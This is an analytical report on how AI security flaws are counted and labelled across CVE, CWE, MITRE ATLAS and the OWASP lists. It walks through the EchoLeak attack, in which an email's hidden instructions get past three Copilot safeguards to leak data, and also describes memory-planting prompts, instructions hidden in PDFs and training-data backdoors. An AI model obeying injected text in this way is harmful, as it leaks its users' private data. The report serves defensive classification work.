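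NVIDIA proposes two tests for whether a flaw in a model should get a CVE. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and the problem must be specific to that model, so that a CVE number would help its users find and fix it. NVIDIA argues that flaws almost never pass either test. An attacker who copies a model by sending it thousands of queries is exploiting weak access controls. One who gets a model to repeat private training data, or uses a jailbreak prompt to make it produce forbidden content, is exploiting a known tendency of trained models, which the surrounding system has to contain. When malicious code hidden in a model file runs as the file loads, the fault lies with the file format or the software that loads it, and switching to a safe format removes the risk.

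NVIDIA allows one exception, for deliberate poisoning. If an attacker tampers with the training data so that a model misbehaves whenever it sees a secret trigger, the damage is in one identifiable file. Users could check whether they have that file and replace it, so a CVE number might be useful. NVIDIA still thinks checks on where data and models come from would often handle the problem better.

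This argument is convincing for jailbreaks and copied models, where a CVE number would give users nothing to install or replace. It is weaker where NVIDIA excludes a problem from CVE because all models share it. Such problems fall under rule 4.2.14, which provides one CVE number for a function that no product can use securely. NVIDIA also describes CVE as a system for fixable weaknesses, but under rule 4.2.7 authorities should assign numbers whether or not a fix exists.

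Amazon's CVE record for Kiro Web, a hosted programming assistant, describes a flaw that let an attacker run commands in a customer's workspace, but only when the assistant used certain models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 or GLM-5. The record names the models in its description but lists only Kiro Web as an affected product. A security team that searched the product field for the models it uses would miss the record.

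The CVE Program's AI working group largely agrees with NVIDIA. According to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the group stressed that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. In October 2025 it showed the Board a draft playbook for companies that release products with AI, covering prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. Board members wanted more precise guidance on telling vulnerabilities apart from weaknesses and exploits.

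In *No CVE, no problem?*, a blog post from the security company Zafran, Keller describes the group's early conclusion about prompt injection. An attack that merely gets past a detection system generally shouldn't get a CVE number, but one that leads to a conventional security problem, such as the exposure of personal data, can. This fits rule 4.1.6, and it means that whether an attack gets a CVE depends partly on its result. Two researchers could use the same trick on two chatbots, and only the one whose chatbot had access to private files would get a CVE.

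*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argues that CVE was built for static flaws in code and that AI needs its own global vulnerability database. The argument is strongest for problems in a model's behaviour, which no patch to the surrounding code would remove. It is weaker for prompt injection in applications, since by late 2026 authorities were regularly assigning CVE numbers to it. If AI had a separate database, the same flaw could also be listed in both.

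### Flaws in hosted services

Many people use AI only through a company's servers, so a supplier's policy on hosted services has a large effect on how many flaws get CVE records. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its servers. The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour. It also excludes flaws found through OpenAI's standard internal security work, so the same mistake may or may not get a record depending on who noticed it.

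Excluding server-side flaws is hard to reconcile with the rule against deciding by type of technology, which specifically mentions cloud services. OpenAI could reply that users don't need to do anything when it repairs its own servers. The need for others to act is one reason authorities should disclose a flaw and assign it a number. But the potential for significant harm is another, and a flaw that exposed millions of private conversations would qualify even if OpenAI repaired it within an hour. The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions.

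Amazon took the opposite approach with Kiro Web. It published a CVE record in November 2026 even though it had already fixed the problem and told customers they didn't need to act. If OpenAI and Amazon each had ten such flaws, CVE might show ten for Amazon and none for OpenAI. Ranking AI companies by their number of CVE records would then penalise the company that disclosed more.

Researchers could try to correct for this by separating hosted services from installed software. Authorities must add a tag to records in which every listed product exists only as a hosted service. CIRCL's copy of the Kiro Web record lacks this tag, although Kiro Web appears to exist only as a hosted service.

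### How many CVE records involve AI?

In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) built a system of several AI agents to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 into three categories: no connection with AI, AI supply chain, and adversarial AI. One agent proposed a label and another criticised it. The supply chain category covers conventional flaws in the software that people use to build and run AI. Adversarial AI covers attacks on the AI itself, which the system sorted further using a taxonomy from NIST.

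| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related | 1.57% | 2,010 |

Two thirds of the AI-related records were therefore conventional flaws in AI software. Records with adversarial implications became more common from 2024. Some attack types in the NIST taxonomy were underrepresented, and Maugeri calls for more research on them and more detailed CVE write-ups.

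Such small shares are sensitive to labelling errors. If the system wrongly marked 0.5% of the unrelated records as adversarial, it would add about 630 records, nearly as many as the whole adversarial group. A conventional flaw that lets an attacker poison a model could fit both AI categories, but it counts in only one.

Counts based on CVE also miss flaws that have no CVE number. In *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 523 applications built on "System One" models, a new kind of AI model that gives software quick decisions with probabilities instead of text. The first public one appeared in September 2026. By late November, the researchers had found 1,359 vulnerabilities in these applications from security advisories and bug reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They also searched CVE and found no relevant records, so an analyst who relied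 on CVE that month would have concluded that these applications had no known vulnerabilities. The researchers suggest that there may not have been enough time for formal disclosure, which is plausible after only ten weeks.

Most of the problems in that study were ordinary. The largest of its 17 types, with 202 cases, was sending sensitive data where it shouldn't go. Another 152 cases involved poor checks on who was using a service or where a request came from. The type closest to prompt injection, in which an application fails to keep trusted and untrusted text apart, had 35 cases, or less than 3%.

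### How CWE organises AI weaknesses

Every CVE record must also give the type or cause of the flaw, and authorities should use CWE labels for this.

MITRE arranges CWE entries in four levels, from most to least abstract: pillar, class, base and variant. CWE-77, command injection, is a class covering software that lets outside input alter a command. CWE-78 is a base that narrows this to operating system commands. Variants are narrower still and usually concern a particular language or technology. MITRE prefers base-level labels because they are specific enough to suggest how to find and prevent the mistake.

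Li and colleagues needed 135 CWE entries to label their 1,359 vulnerabilities, and some of these entries were special cases of others. For example, storing secrets unencrypted in a file (CWE-313) is a special case of storing them unencrypted anywhere (CWE-312). They also found that the entry for incorrect authorisation covered failures with quite different causes, while closely related failures in checking a model's answer fell under separate entries. They abandoned CWE as their main classification and created their own types, assigning one main type to each flaw.

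Four CWE entries are specific to AI:

| Entry | Level | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | Class | A recognition system doesn't handle images, sounds or other inputs that someone has altered to fool it |
| CWE-1426 | Base | Software doesn't properly check what a generative AI component produces |
| CWE-1427 | Base | Software builds prompts in a way that keeps the model from telling users' text from developers' instructions |
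| CWE-1434 | Base | A generative model's settings cause too many wrong or unexpected outputs |

CWE-1427 is the entry for prompt injection. MITRE added it in version 4.16, drawing on proposals from 2023 and 2024, and it is a child of command injection. According to the change history that CIRCL reproduces, version 5.0, from October 2026, changed only the entry's illustrative examples. The definition and usage advice stayed the same, so a broader definition would not explain a jump in CWE-1427 records after October.

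In April 2026 MITRE added three groupings to help people find the CWE entries relevant to AI. CWE-1446 collects the four AI-specific weaknesses, CWE-1447 collects general weaknesses that often appear in AI products, and CWE-1448 is a "view" that combines the two. Nobody may use any of the three to label a real vulnerability. CWE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* explains that categories are informal groupings for browsing, not weaknesses, and that MITRE has discouraged their use as labels since 2019.

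The ban makes sense, because an engineer can't tell from "specific to AI" what went wrong. But it leaves no CWE label that marks a flaw as AI-related in general. Anyone who wants to count all AI-related flaws has to add up the records for the individual CWE entries and remove duplicates.

The two categories overlap. CWE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* puts 4 entries in the first category and 16 in the second, but these cover only 17 different weaknesses because CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434 are in both. This is strange because the second category is supposed to hold weaknesses that are also frequent in products without AI, and CWE-1427, a flaw in how a product builds prompts for a language model, can't occur in a product without one.

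MITRE notes in both documents that it is still difficult to distinguish common attacks on AI from the weaknesses that allow them. Prompt injection, for example, is an attack but has its own CWE entry.

### Which labels do prompt injection flaws carry?

In early December 2026, CIRCL listed 32 CVE records with the label CWE-1427. By comparison, there were 48,171 CVE records in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), and Maugeri's study includes roughly 670 adversarial AI records. Because that study covers an earlier period and includes attacks other than prompt injection, the gap between 670 and 32 doesn't show how many records are missing the label. Still, it suggests that searching for CWE-1427 alone is a poor way to find AI attacks in CVE.

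At least 8 of the 32 records date from the six weeks after October 20. VulnCheck assigned 4 of these 8, so the apparent growth may partly reflect one company's labelling habits.

At least one of the 32 appears to be mislabeled. On December 3, IBM published a flaw in its IBM i operating system that lets a user gain administrator privileges through a badly specified call to a software library. The description doesn't mention a language model or a prompt. IBM may have meant CWE-427, which covers programs that look for code in places an attacker can control. If so, a conventional flaw was classified as an AI flaw because of one extra digit in the label. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added its own assessment to the record within a day, but the label remained.

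A prompt injection flaw might carry a label other than CWE-1427 because its record was published before MITRE created that entry. MITRE also advises that a different entry may be more suitable if the main problem is jailbreaking, or if the prompt included material from an outside source that the developer shouldn't have trusted. The second case is called indirect prompt injection and includes EchoLeak, the email attack on Copilot. MITRE doesn't name the entry to use instead. VulnCheck labelled both Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha CWE-1427 even though the records' titles contain the words "indirect prompt injection". This isn't necessarily an error, because MITRE says only that another label "might" be needed.

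A single attack usually exploits several mistakes, so more than one CWE label can fit. In Vibe-Trading, text on a web page could influence the model, which fits CWE-1427 (prompt injection). The software then ran the model's commands without checking them, which fits CWE-1426 and arguably CWE-78 (operating system command injection). It also fetched any web address it was given, a flaw described in the record as server-side request forgery (CWE-918). VulnCheck used only CWE-1427. For Kiro Web, where an attacker could also make an agent run commands, Amazon used both CWE-78 and CWE-1427. If each flaw could carry only one label and the conventional mistake took priority, neither flaw would be counted as prompt injection.

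The general weaknesses in CWE-1447 are the likeliest places to find the remaining cases:

| What the attack achieves or exploits | Older label |
|---|---|
| The agent runs an attacker's commands | CWE-77 or CWE-78, command injection |
| The agent runs an attacker's program code | CWE-94 or CWE-95, code injection |
| The model's answer contains code that runs in a browser | CWE-79, cross-site scripting |
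| The agent opens files outside its permitted folder | CWE-22, path traversal |
| The agent sends requests to systems that it shouldn't reach | CWE-918, server-side request forgery |
| Nobody checks whether the user may take the action | CWE-862, missing authorisation |
| The agent has more access than it needs | CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges |

MITRE lists "excessive agency", the name of an OWASP category, as another term for CWE-250, which also covers ordinary programs that run with too much access. Mapping all CWE-250 records to the OWASP category would therefore include many flaws unrelated to AI.

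A flaw in the software that prepares a document for the model can also carry a conventional label. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) describes a student who hides instructions in a PDF to get a better grade from an AI marker. A system has to unpack such files before the model can read them, and several recent vulnerabilities were in this step. Some systems unpacked files in a way that let an attacker run code, a flaw that corresponds to CWE-502. People may discuss such a case as prompt injection, although the flaw that gets the CVE number is of a type known for decades.

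Searching the descriptions for "prompt injection" would find some relevant records that lack the CWE-1427 label, but it would miss others that have it. Amazon's records for Kiro Web and for the credential leak in Strands Agents Tools both carry the label, and neither description contains the phrase. The best available method is probably to combine labels with a text search and have people read the results.

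### NIST's limits on enrichment

For years, a second organisation, NIST, also checked the labels. It runs the National Vulnerability Database, which copies every CVE record, and its staff add severity scores, lists of affected products and CWE labels. This is called enrichment.

In April 2026 NIST announced that it would no longer try to enrich every record, because the number of submissions had grown too fast. It now prioritizes vulnerabilities that CISA lists as already exploited, and those in software that the US federal government uses or that a 2021 executive order defines as critical. Other records still enter the database, but NIST doesn't schedule them for enrichment.

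Many AI agents are small open-source projects that probably fall outside all three groups. The labels on their flaws will usually stay as the numbering authority wrote them, so differences in how companies like VulnCheck and Amazon label flaws will affect the totals more than before. Since August 2026, an authority that can't yet determine a flaw's type may also publish the record without one. It must add the type once it has enough information, but if it forgets, NIST is now less likely to fill the gap. Participants at a July 2026 forum had already said that gaps in enrichment confuse people who use the data, according to notes published by the CVE Program (2026).

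## How do MITRE ATLAS, OWASP and CWE label the same attack?

MITRE arranges ATLAS as a matrix. Each column is a tactic, a goal an attacker has at some stage, such as getting into a system or taking data out of it. The column lists techniques for achieving that goal, and some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, the catalogue began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and others. By October 2021 it had 16 tactics, 14 of them from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue (MITRE, 2021).

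A technique can sit under several tactics because one action can serve more than one goal. Someone who plants false records in a model's training data may be preparing a later attack or making sure a foothold survives the next update. Adding up the techniques under each tactic can therefore count some of them more than once. The tactics themselves can also change. In April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's "defense evasion" tactic into "stealth" and "defense impairment", so a chart of attacks by tactic would now have two bars instead of one, even for old attacks.

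An ATLAS case study breaks one attack or demonstration into steps, each using a technique, so a single case usually has several techniques. Microsoft describes a campaign in which companies hid instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons, telling the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. It gave the campaign two ATLAS codes, AML.T0051 for the prompt injection and AML.T0080 for planting something in the assistant's memory. It also found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies, so the total depends on whether a report counts campaigns, techniques, companies or prompts.

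### What a count of techniques measures

ATLAS had 16 tactics in both October 2021 and November 2025, but the number of techniques grew from 30 to 84. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives a total of 66 for October 2025, so the number rose by 27% in about a month. The rise came from MITRE and its partners writing more entries, not from a matching increase in attacks. Cunningham and Dotter attribute more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques to one phase of their joint project. The November version has 140 entries if sub-techniques are counted.

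A count of techniques measures how many methods MITRE has described, which is useful to a security team that wants to know what share of them it can detect. It doesn't measure how often attackers use a method or how much damage they do with it. In September 2025 MITRE ATLAS added a "maturity" field to each technique. A technique marked "feasible" has worked in a research or academic setting, and it adds as much to the total as one that criminals use every day.

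Figures that carry the ATLAS name can also be hard to interpret. Krawczyk and colleagues quote an analysis of 500 attacks from a "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset", of which 53.6% targeted the model, 35.2% the data and 11.2% the deployment. ATLAS had only 42 case studies in November 2025, so the 500 attacks can't be its case studies. Readers can't tell what the percentages measure without knowing what was counted as an attack.

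### EchoLeak's official labels

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider's email leak private data. According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), researchers at Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it on its servers in May. The details became public on June 11, and there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

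The attack got past three safeguards. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions missed the email because it read like normal business correspondence. When the user later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files, followed the email's instructions and put private data into a link. A second filter should have removed the link but didn't recognise its format. The user's app then automatically loaded the link as an image. The third safeguard, a list of permitted sites, didn't block this because the request went through a Microsoft Teams service on the list.

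Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection that attackers could use to extract data from an AI system in everyday use. Willison (2025), the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection", saw it as an extended variant of attacks already found in a dozen products. If he is right, EchoLeak would add a new case study to ATLAS but not necessarily a new technique.

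Microsoft assigned EchoLeak the number CVE-2025-32711. The copy of the record at GCVE (2025) has the label CWE-74, which covers injection flaws of every kind. Until February 20, 2026, the label was CWE-77, command injection, according to the change history in *CVE-2025-32711*, another copy of the record. CWE-77 is a special case of CWE-74, so the change made the label less specific and moved it further from CWE-1427, the prompt injection entry under CWE-77. MITRE's advice on indirect injection permits this, but a count based on CWE-1427 won't include EchoLeak.

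Copies of a vulnerability record can keep an old label after the original changes. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, still has CWE-77, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, or "critical". Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, from a security company, has CWE-74 and a severity of 7.5, or "high". An analyst counting critical command injection flaws would include EchoLeak if they used INCIBE's copy but not if they used Intruder's.

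### EchoLeak in the OWASP language-model list

Reddy and Gujral divide the attack into six steps and match each to the 2023 edition of OWASP's list of language-model risks. They use five entries: prompt injection (LLM01), insecure output handling (LLM02), sensitive information disclosure (LLM06), excessive agency (LLM08) and overreliance (LLM09), which means trusting a model's output too much.

In a round-up of incidents from July 2025, OWASP (2025) gave EchoLeak only two labels, LLM02 and LLM09. It calls LLM09 overreliance, as Reddy and Gujral do, but it calls LLM02 "Indirect Prompt Injection". That name doesn't match either edition of the OWASP list compared in HackerOne's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025*. LLM02 was insecure output handling in the older edition and sensitive information disclosure in the newer one. Prompt injection was LLM01 in both.

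The two mappings of EchoLeak share the codes LLM02 and LLM09, but the category names they share are prompt injection and overreliance. The round-up has similar errors elsewhere. LLM07 is "Insecure Plugin Design" for one exploit and "Insufficient Authentication" for another, so a program that tallied OWASP's own labels by code would group unrelated problems.

OWASP reuses its codes across editions, so even a carefully labelled table of them is ambiguous unless it names the edition. Of the five codes that Reddy and Gujral chose, only LLM01 has the same meaning in the 2025 edition. LLM06 changed from sensitive information disclosure to excessive agency, and LLM08 changed from excessive agency to vector and embedding weaknesses.

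### The separate list for agents

OWASP published its list for AI agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) explains that the language-model list already covered excessive agency, but that systems which plan and act on their own needed a closer look. As a result, the two lists overlap. The table below pairs each agent entry with the closest entries in the 2025 edition of the language-model list. The pairs are based on the entries' definitions and are not OWASP's official mapping.

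| Agent entry | What it covers | Nearest language-model entry |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | An attacker's text changes what the agent tries to do | Prompt injection |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent makes unsafe use of a tool it is allowed to use | Excessive agency |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Someone abuses credentials or inherited access | Excessive agency |
| ASI04 Supply chain vulnerabilities | A plugin, package, model or update is hostile or altered | Supply chain vulnerabilities |
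| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Code runs where it shouldn't be able to | Improper output handling |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored information affects later behaviour | Data and model poisoning; vector and embedding weaknesses |
| ASI07 Insecure communication between agents | Someone fakes, alters or intercepts messages | None |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | A fault spreads to other agents or workflows | None |
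| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A person acts on an agent's wrong or deceptive output | Misinformation |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent behaves harmfully or deceptively on its own | None |

Seven of the ten entries closely match an entry in the other list, so most incidents involving agents could go into both. OWASP's own round-up for early 2026 assigns each of its eight incidents to both lists, according to the news site Claw Times. In one incident, attackers used Anthropic's AI model Claude to help break into Mexican government agencies and exposed about 150 GB of tax and voter data. Its labels include excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure from one list and tool misuse from the other. Adding the two lists' incident counts together would give a total of at least 16 instead of eight.

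Sotiropoulos and colleagues list EchoLeak only as an example of agent goal hijack. It could also qualify for ASI06 under the rules that Kumar and colleagues wrote for their registry. They assign that label when someone corrupts retrievable information and this affects an agent's later reasoning. EchoLeak fits that description fairly well because its email waits in a mailbox until Copilot fetches it.

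### How many labels did one flaw produce?

| Scheme | Label for EchoLeak | Who chose it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | CVE-2025-32711 | Microsoft | Official |
| CWE | CWE-74 (formerly CWE-77) | Microsoft | Official |
| OWASP language-model list, 2023 edition | LLM01, LLM02, LLM06, LLM08, LLM09 | Reddy and Gujral | Analysts' |
| OWASP language-model list, edition unclear | LLM02, LLM09 | OWASP round-up | Analysts' |
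| OWASP agent list | ASI01 | Sotiropoulos and colleagues | Analysts', as an example |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051, and probably others | By analogy with Microsoft's labels for the summary buttons | Unofficial |

EchoLeak has one CVE number and, leaving out ATLAS, nine category labels, of which only CWE-74 is official. LLM02 and LLM09 each appear twice, so there are seven different codes. The ATLAS technique brings the total to eight, and an analyst who also labelled the retrieval of the email and the theft of the data would add more. Reddy and Gujral also match the attack to five entries in OWASP's list for web applications and ten US government security controls.

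These labels all describe the same flaw, and none is necessarily wrong. The flaw had no known victims, and Microsoft fixed it before the public heard of it.

Large collections also give each entry several labels. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an online index of more than 7,000 entries, maps every entry to both OWASP lists, ATLAS and a NIST framework. With one label from each of these four schemes, 7,000 entries would have 28,000 labels.

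### Why crosswalks can't convert totals

People make a crosswalk by comparing the definitions in two schemes and pairing the categories that overlap. OWASP's published mappings for its language-model list, which also cover its agent list, are useful for looking things up. For example, a developer worried about prompt injection can use them to find the attack techniques to test for and the coding mistakes to avoid.

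Totals are another matter, because a crosswalk records which categories can go together and not how often they do. Suppose a database has 30 incidents under agent goal hijack and 20 under tool misuse, and an analyst wants to know the totals for the language-model list. An invented crosswalk pairs goal hijack with prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. It pairs tool misuse with sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Even if each incident can have only one new label, the results could fall anywhere in these ranges:

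| Language-model entry | Fewest incidents | Most incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0 | 30 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 0 | 50 |
| Excessive agency | 0 | 20 |

Any of the three could come first. If an incident can have both labels that the crosswalk allows, the number of labels could also be anywhere from 50 to 100. The analyst has to go back and relabel the incidents.

An analyst can convert a narrow category to a broader one that contains it. Every command injection flaw (CWE-77) is an injection flaw (CWE-74), so the analyst can add the two categories' totals, counting flaws with both labels only once. But an analyst can't use a broad label alone to identify the narrower category. After EchoLeak's label changed to CWE-74, the label did not distinguish it from attacks on ordinary databases.

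Most published mappings between AI security schemes are less tidy than this one. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) divides an attack into seven components, such as the payload (the instructions themselves) and the harmless-looking document that carries them. It then maps these components to the seven stages of another scheme, the Promptware Kill Chain, in a "many-to-many crosswalk". The payload alone corresponds to five of the seven stages, including scouting for targets, spreading to other tools and achieving the final goal. The first stage, gaining access, can correspond to the route into the system, the document and the way the attacker hides the instructions. A reader who knows only the total for payloads can therefore tell almost nothing about how many attacks reached each stage.

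Kumar and colleagues mapped their records individually. Of the 451 records in the agent list's scope, 271 kept at least one label that a curator had chosen earlier, 175 got their labels only from written rules, and 5 needed an explicit exception. They still decline to rank risks by the resulting counts, because the categories overlap and the rules derive some labels from others.

### The case for many labels

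The approach behind ATLAS, which is to record each step, describes an attack better than a single label does. "Prompt injection" explains how EchoLeak began but not why data left the company. An engineer who knew only that label might spend months improving the filter that missed the email. An engineer who knew every step would have more places to stop the attack.

Reddy and Gujral compare possible defences in this way, which a single label would not have allowed. They argue that marking outside text so that Copilot treats it as less trustworthy would help against the injection but might not stop the leak. Strict limits on which sites the app can contact would not prevent the injection, but they would stop the automatic loading that carried the data out. These conclusions come from reasoning, not experiments.

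Separate techniques can also be tested separately. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripted attacks, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots, that security teams can run on their own systems. McHugh gives an example of a conventional database attack hidden in instructions to an agent. He argues that a detector for malicious chat messages and a detector for database attacks would each miss a different half of it.

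These advantages disappear when someone counts labels as incidents. The number of labels depends partly on how closely people have studied an attack. EchoLeak got five language-model entries in a paper devoted to it and two in a round-up of 14 exploits. An equally serious attack known only from a news story might get one. McHugh expects analysts to keep disagreeing, even with his written rules, about where one of an attacker's objectives ends and the next begins.

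It is safer to calculate a technique's share as a fraction of case studies than as a fraction of labels. If prompt injection appeared in 14 of 42 case studies, its share would be a third, however many other techniques those cases involved. Such shares would still describe the cases MITRE selected rather than attacks in general.

Another option is to store each record's dominant label first, as the registry of Kumar and colleagues does. Analysts can then use that label for totals and the rest for searching. But someone has to decide which label is dominant. For EchoLeak, an engineer concerned with the injection might choose a different label from a customer concerned with the leaked file.

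## Does the OWASP ranking for language models match recorded incidents?

OWASP's ranking of language-model risks only weakly matches recorded incidents. The 2026 edition is the first to use incidents, which account for a quarter of the weight. A survey of practitioners accounts for the rest.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security-testing software, gives these positions and changes:

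| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | Change in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Adds attacks through images, audio and video, and instructions that stay in a model's memory |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | None listed |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Refers readers to the separate list for agents |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Adds misplaced trust in components |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Adds attacks through fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model |
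| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Shifts from service outages to runaway costs |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Adds wrong answers that cause software to act |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Formerly "system prompt leakage"; now covers all text hidden from the user |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | None |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Adds apps that automatically load links in a model's answer |

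Unbounded consumption rose four places and excessive agency rose three, although Invicti calls the rise of excessive agency the biggest on the list. Improper output handling fell five places even though its definition grew. Advait Patel, a security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, attributes the drop to other risks becoming more urgent rather than to output handling becoming safe. The wider definition now covers the last step of EchoLeak, in which the user's app loaded an image link that carried the data out. EchoLeak therefore fits the first, second and last entries on the list.

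### How votes and incidents become one ranking

Lambros and Wilson worked with 20 candidate categories: the ten 2025 entries, six new ones, and four narrower risks that OWASP merged into broader entries. About 29 practitioners scored the candidates for importance, and each candidate's median rank became its expert rank, which counts for three quarters of the final ranking. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) credits "hundreds of AI security experts" with developing the list, though many of them may have helped to write the document without scoring the candidates. Invicti defends the weighting because it respects the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, but the expert ranks came from only about 29.

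The incident data began as 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to label. Of these, 6,297 came from three databases of software vulnerabilities: CVE, GitHub's advisory database and OSV, which covers open-source software. The other 342 came from AIAAIC, a database of harms and controversies involving AI. About 95% of the labeled incidents are therefore records of flaws, many of which attackers may never have used. Each record counts equally, so a flaw with no known victims, such as EchoLeak, has the same weight as an attack that hurt thousands of people.

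GitHub's database and OSV also republish many flaws that already have CVE numbers. Lambros and Wilson describe no step for removing duplicates, and other researchers can't easily check for them because the published records use internal identifiers instead of CVE numbers.

Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) read each record separately and voted for one category, or for "out of scope" if none fitted. Lambros and Wilson then corrected the counts for precision and recall, allowing for uncertainty in both. Their statistical model produced 16,000 plausible sets of incident rates, each with its own ranking. A category's 90% interval covers the middle 90% of its ranks.

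For the final list, the OWASP project put votes and incident rates on a common scale and weighted them 0.75 and 0.25, respectively. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders feared that one noisy year of data might otherwise override the practitioners' votes. They wanted incidents to move an entry when the gap between the two measures was large, but not to determine the whole list.

Incidents did not directly affect the positions of three entries: data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, and vector and embedding weaknesses. Nearly all their records came from one kind of source, so Lambros and Wilson couldn't estimate how many cases they had missed and ranked these entries by the vote alone. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth on that vote. The 6,639 incidents count for a quarter of the ranking for only the other seven entries, though Constantin (2026), in *The hardest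 AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, reports that share for the ranking as a whole.

### Where experts and incidents disagree

Weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones, is 0.20 between the two rankings, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Lambros and Wilson call this weak agreement and say it could be due to chance. The top of the interval would count as moderate agreement by the usual convention, so 17 measurable categories are too few to show much about how closely the rankings match.

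They are more certain about five individual disagreements. In the table below, brackets show 90% intervals. The last two columns are simple weighted averages of the two ranks, and a lower average means a higher place. These averages only approximate the study's own blend, which also accounts for how far apart the categories are.

| Category | Expert rank | Incident rank | Average at 75/25 | Average at 50/50 |
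|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) | 3.75 | 6.5 |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) | 7 | 10 |
| MCP tool interface exploitation | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) | 9.25 | 11.5 |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) | 10.25 | 7.5 |
| Weaponised LLM abuse | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) | 14.75 | 12.5 |

With these averages, prompt injection is far ahead of misinformation at the weights OWASP chose, but barely ahead at equal weights. It falls behind if the vote's weight drops below about 45%. No statistical test can determine the right weight, because it depends on how much OWASP trusts practitioners relative to the databases.

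Prompt injection's rank by recorded incidents is also very uncertain. OWASP said that prompt injection would miss the top ten on raw incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine. After correction for labelling errors, its median rank is twelfth, but the data are compatible with any rank from fourth to eighteenth.

Persistent memory poisoning means planting false information that an AI system keeps and uses later. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Both categories have better averages than misinformation under the 75/25 blend, but only misinformation is on the published list because OWASP's working group kept all six new candidates off it. Votes and incidents only decided the order of the ten categories already on the list. OWASP may have seen less need for the two new ones because its list for agents covers memory poisoning and tool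 misuse.

The data also support a less exact order than the one OWASP published. Lambros and Wilson sort the ten entries into three tiers:

| Tier | Entries | How firm the order is |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure | First place depends on the blending method |
| Middle | Excessive agency, supply chain, data and model poisoning | Their likely positions overlap |
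| Tail | The other five | Unbounded consumption leads, and the last four have no clear order |

Prompt injection comes first when the blend uses scores, but sensitive information disclosure comes first when it uses only ranks. Each of the last four entries reaches the top five in fewer than one in twenty of the 16,000 draws, and the study can't distinguish seventh place from tenth. OWASP still numbered these entries from seventh to tenth, and Infosecurity Magazine describes misinformation's rise from ninth to seventh as significant. Excessive agency's move into the middle tier is the only clear one the study finds.

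It is also easy to misreport where expert opinion and recorded incidents match. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, says they match most clearly on excessive agency. Lambros and Wilson instead name sensitive information disclosure as the category near the top of both rankings.

### Three categories for one deepfake

A political deepfake video can count as misinformation, weaponised abuse or cross-modal bypass. Each record has only one main label in the count, so the choice of label determines which risk the video supports:

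| Label for the video | Effect on the published list |
|---|---|
| Misinformation | Supports the entry in seventh place |
| Weaponised LLM abuse | None, because OWASP left this candidate off |
| Cross-modal safety bypass | Adds to the broader entry that absorbed this candidate |

The third label matters because the study folds narrow categories into broad ones by adding their incident rates together. Suppose a broad entry has 100 incidents, a narrow one has 60, and another has 130. The entry with 130 ranks first until the narrow entry is folded into the broad one, which then has 160. Each record has only one label, so no record is counted twice, but folding the categories changes the ranking.

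When a broad entry absorbs another category, it keeps the better of their two ranks in the expert vote. An entry that experts placed ninth would become fourth if it absorbed a category they placed fourth. Folding categories together can therefore improve a broad entry's figures but never worsen them.

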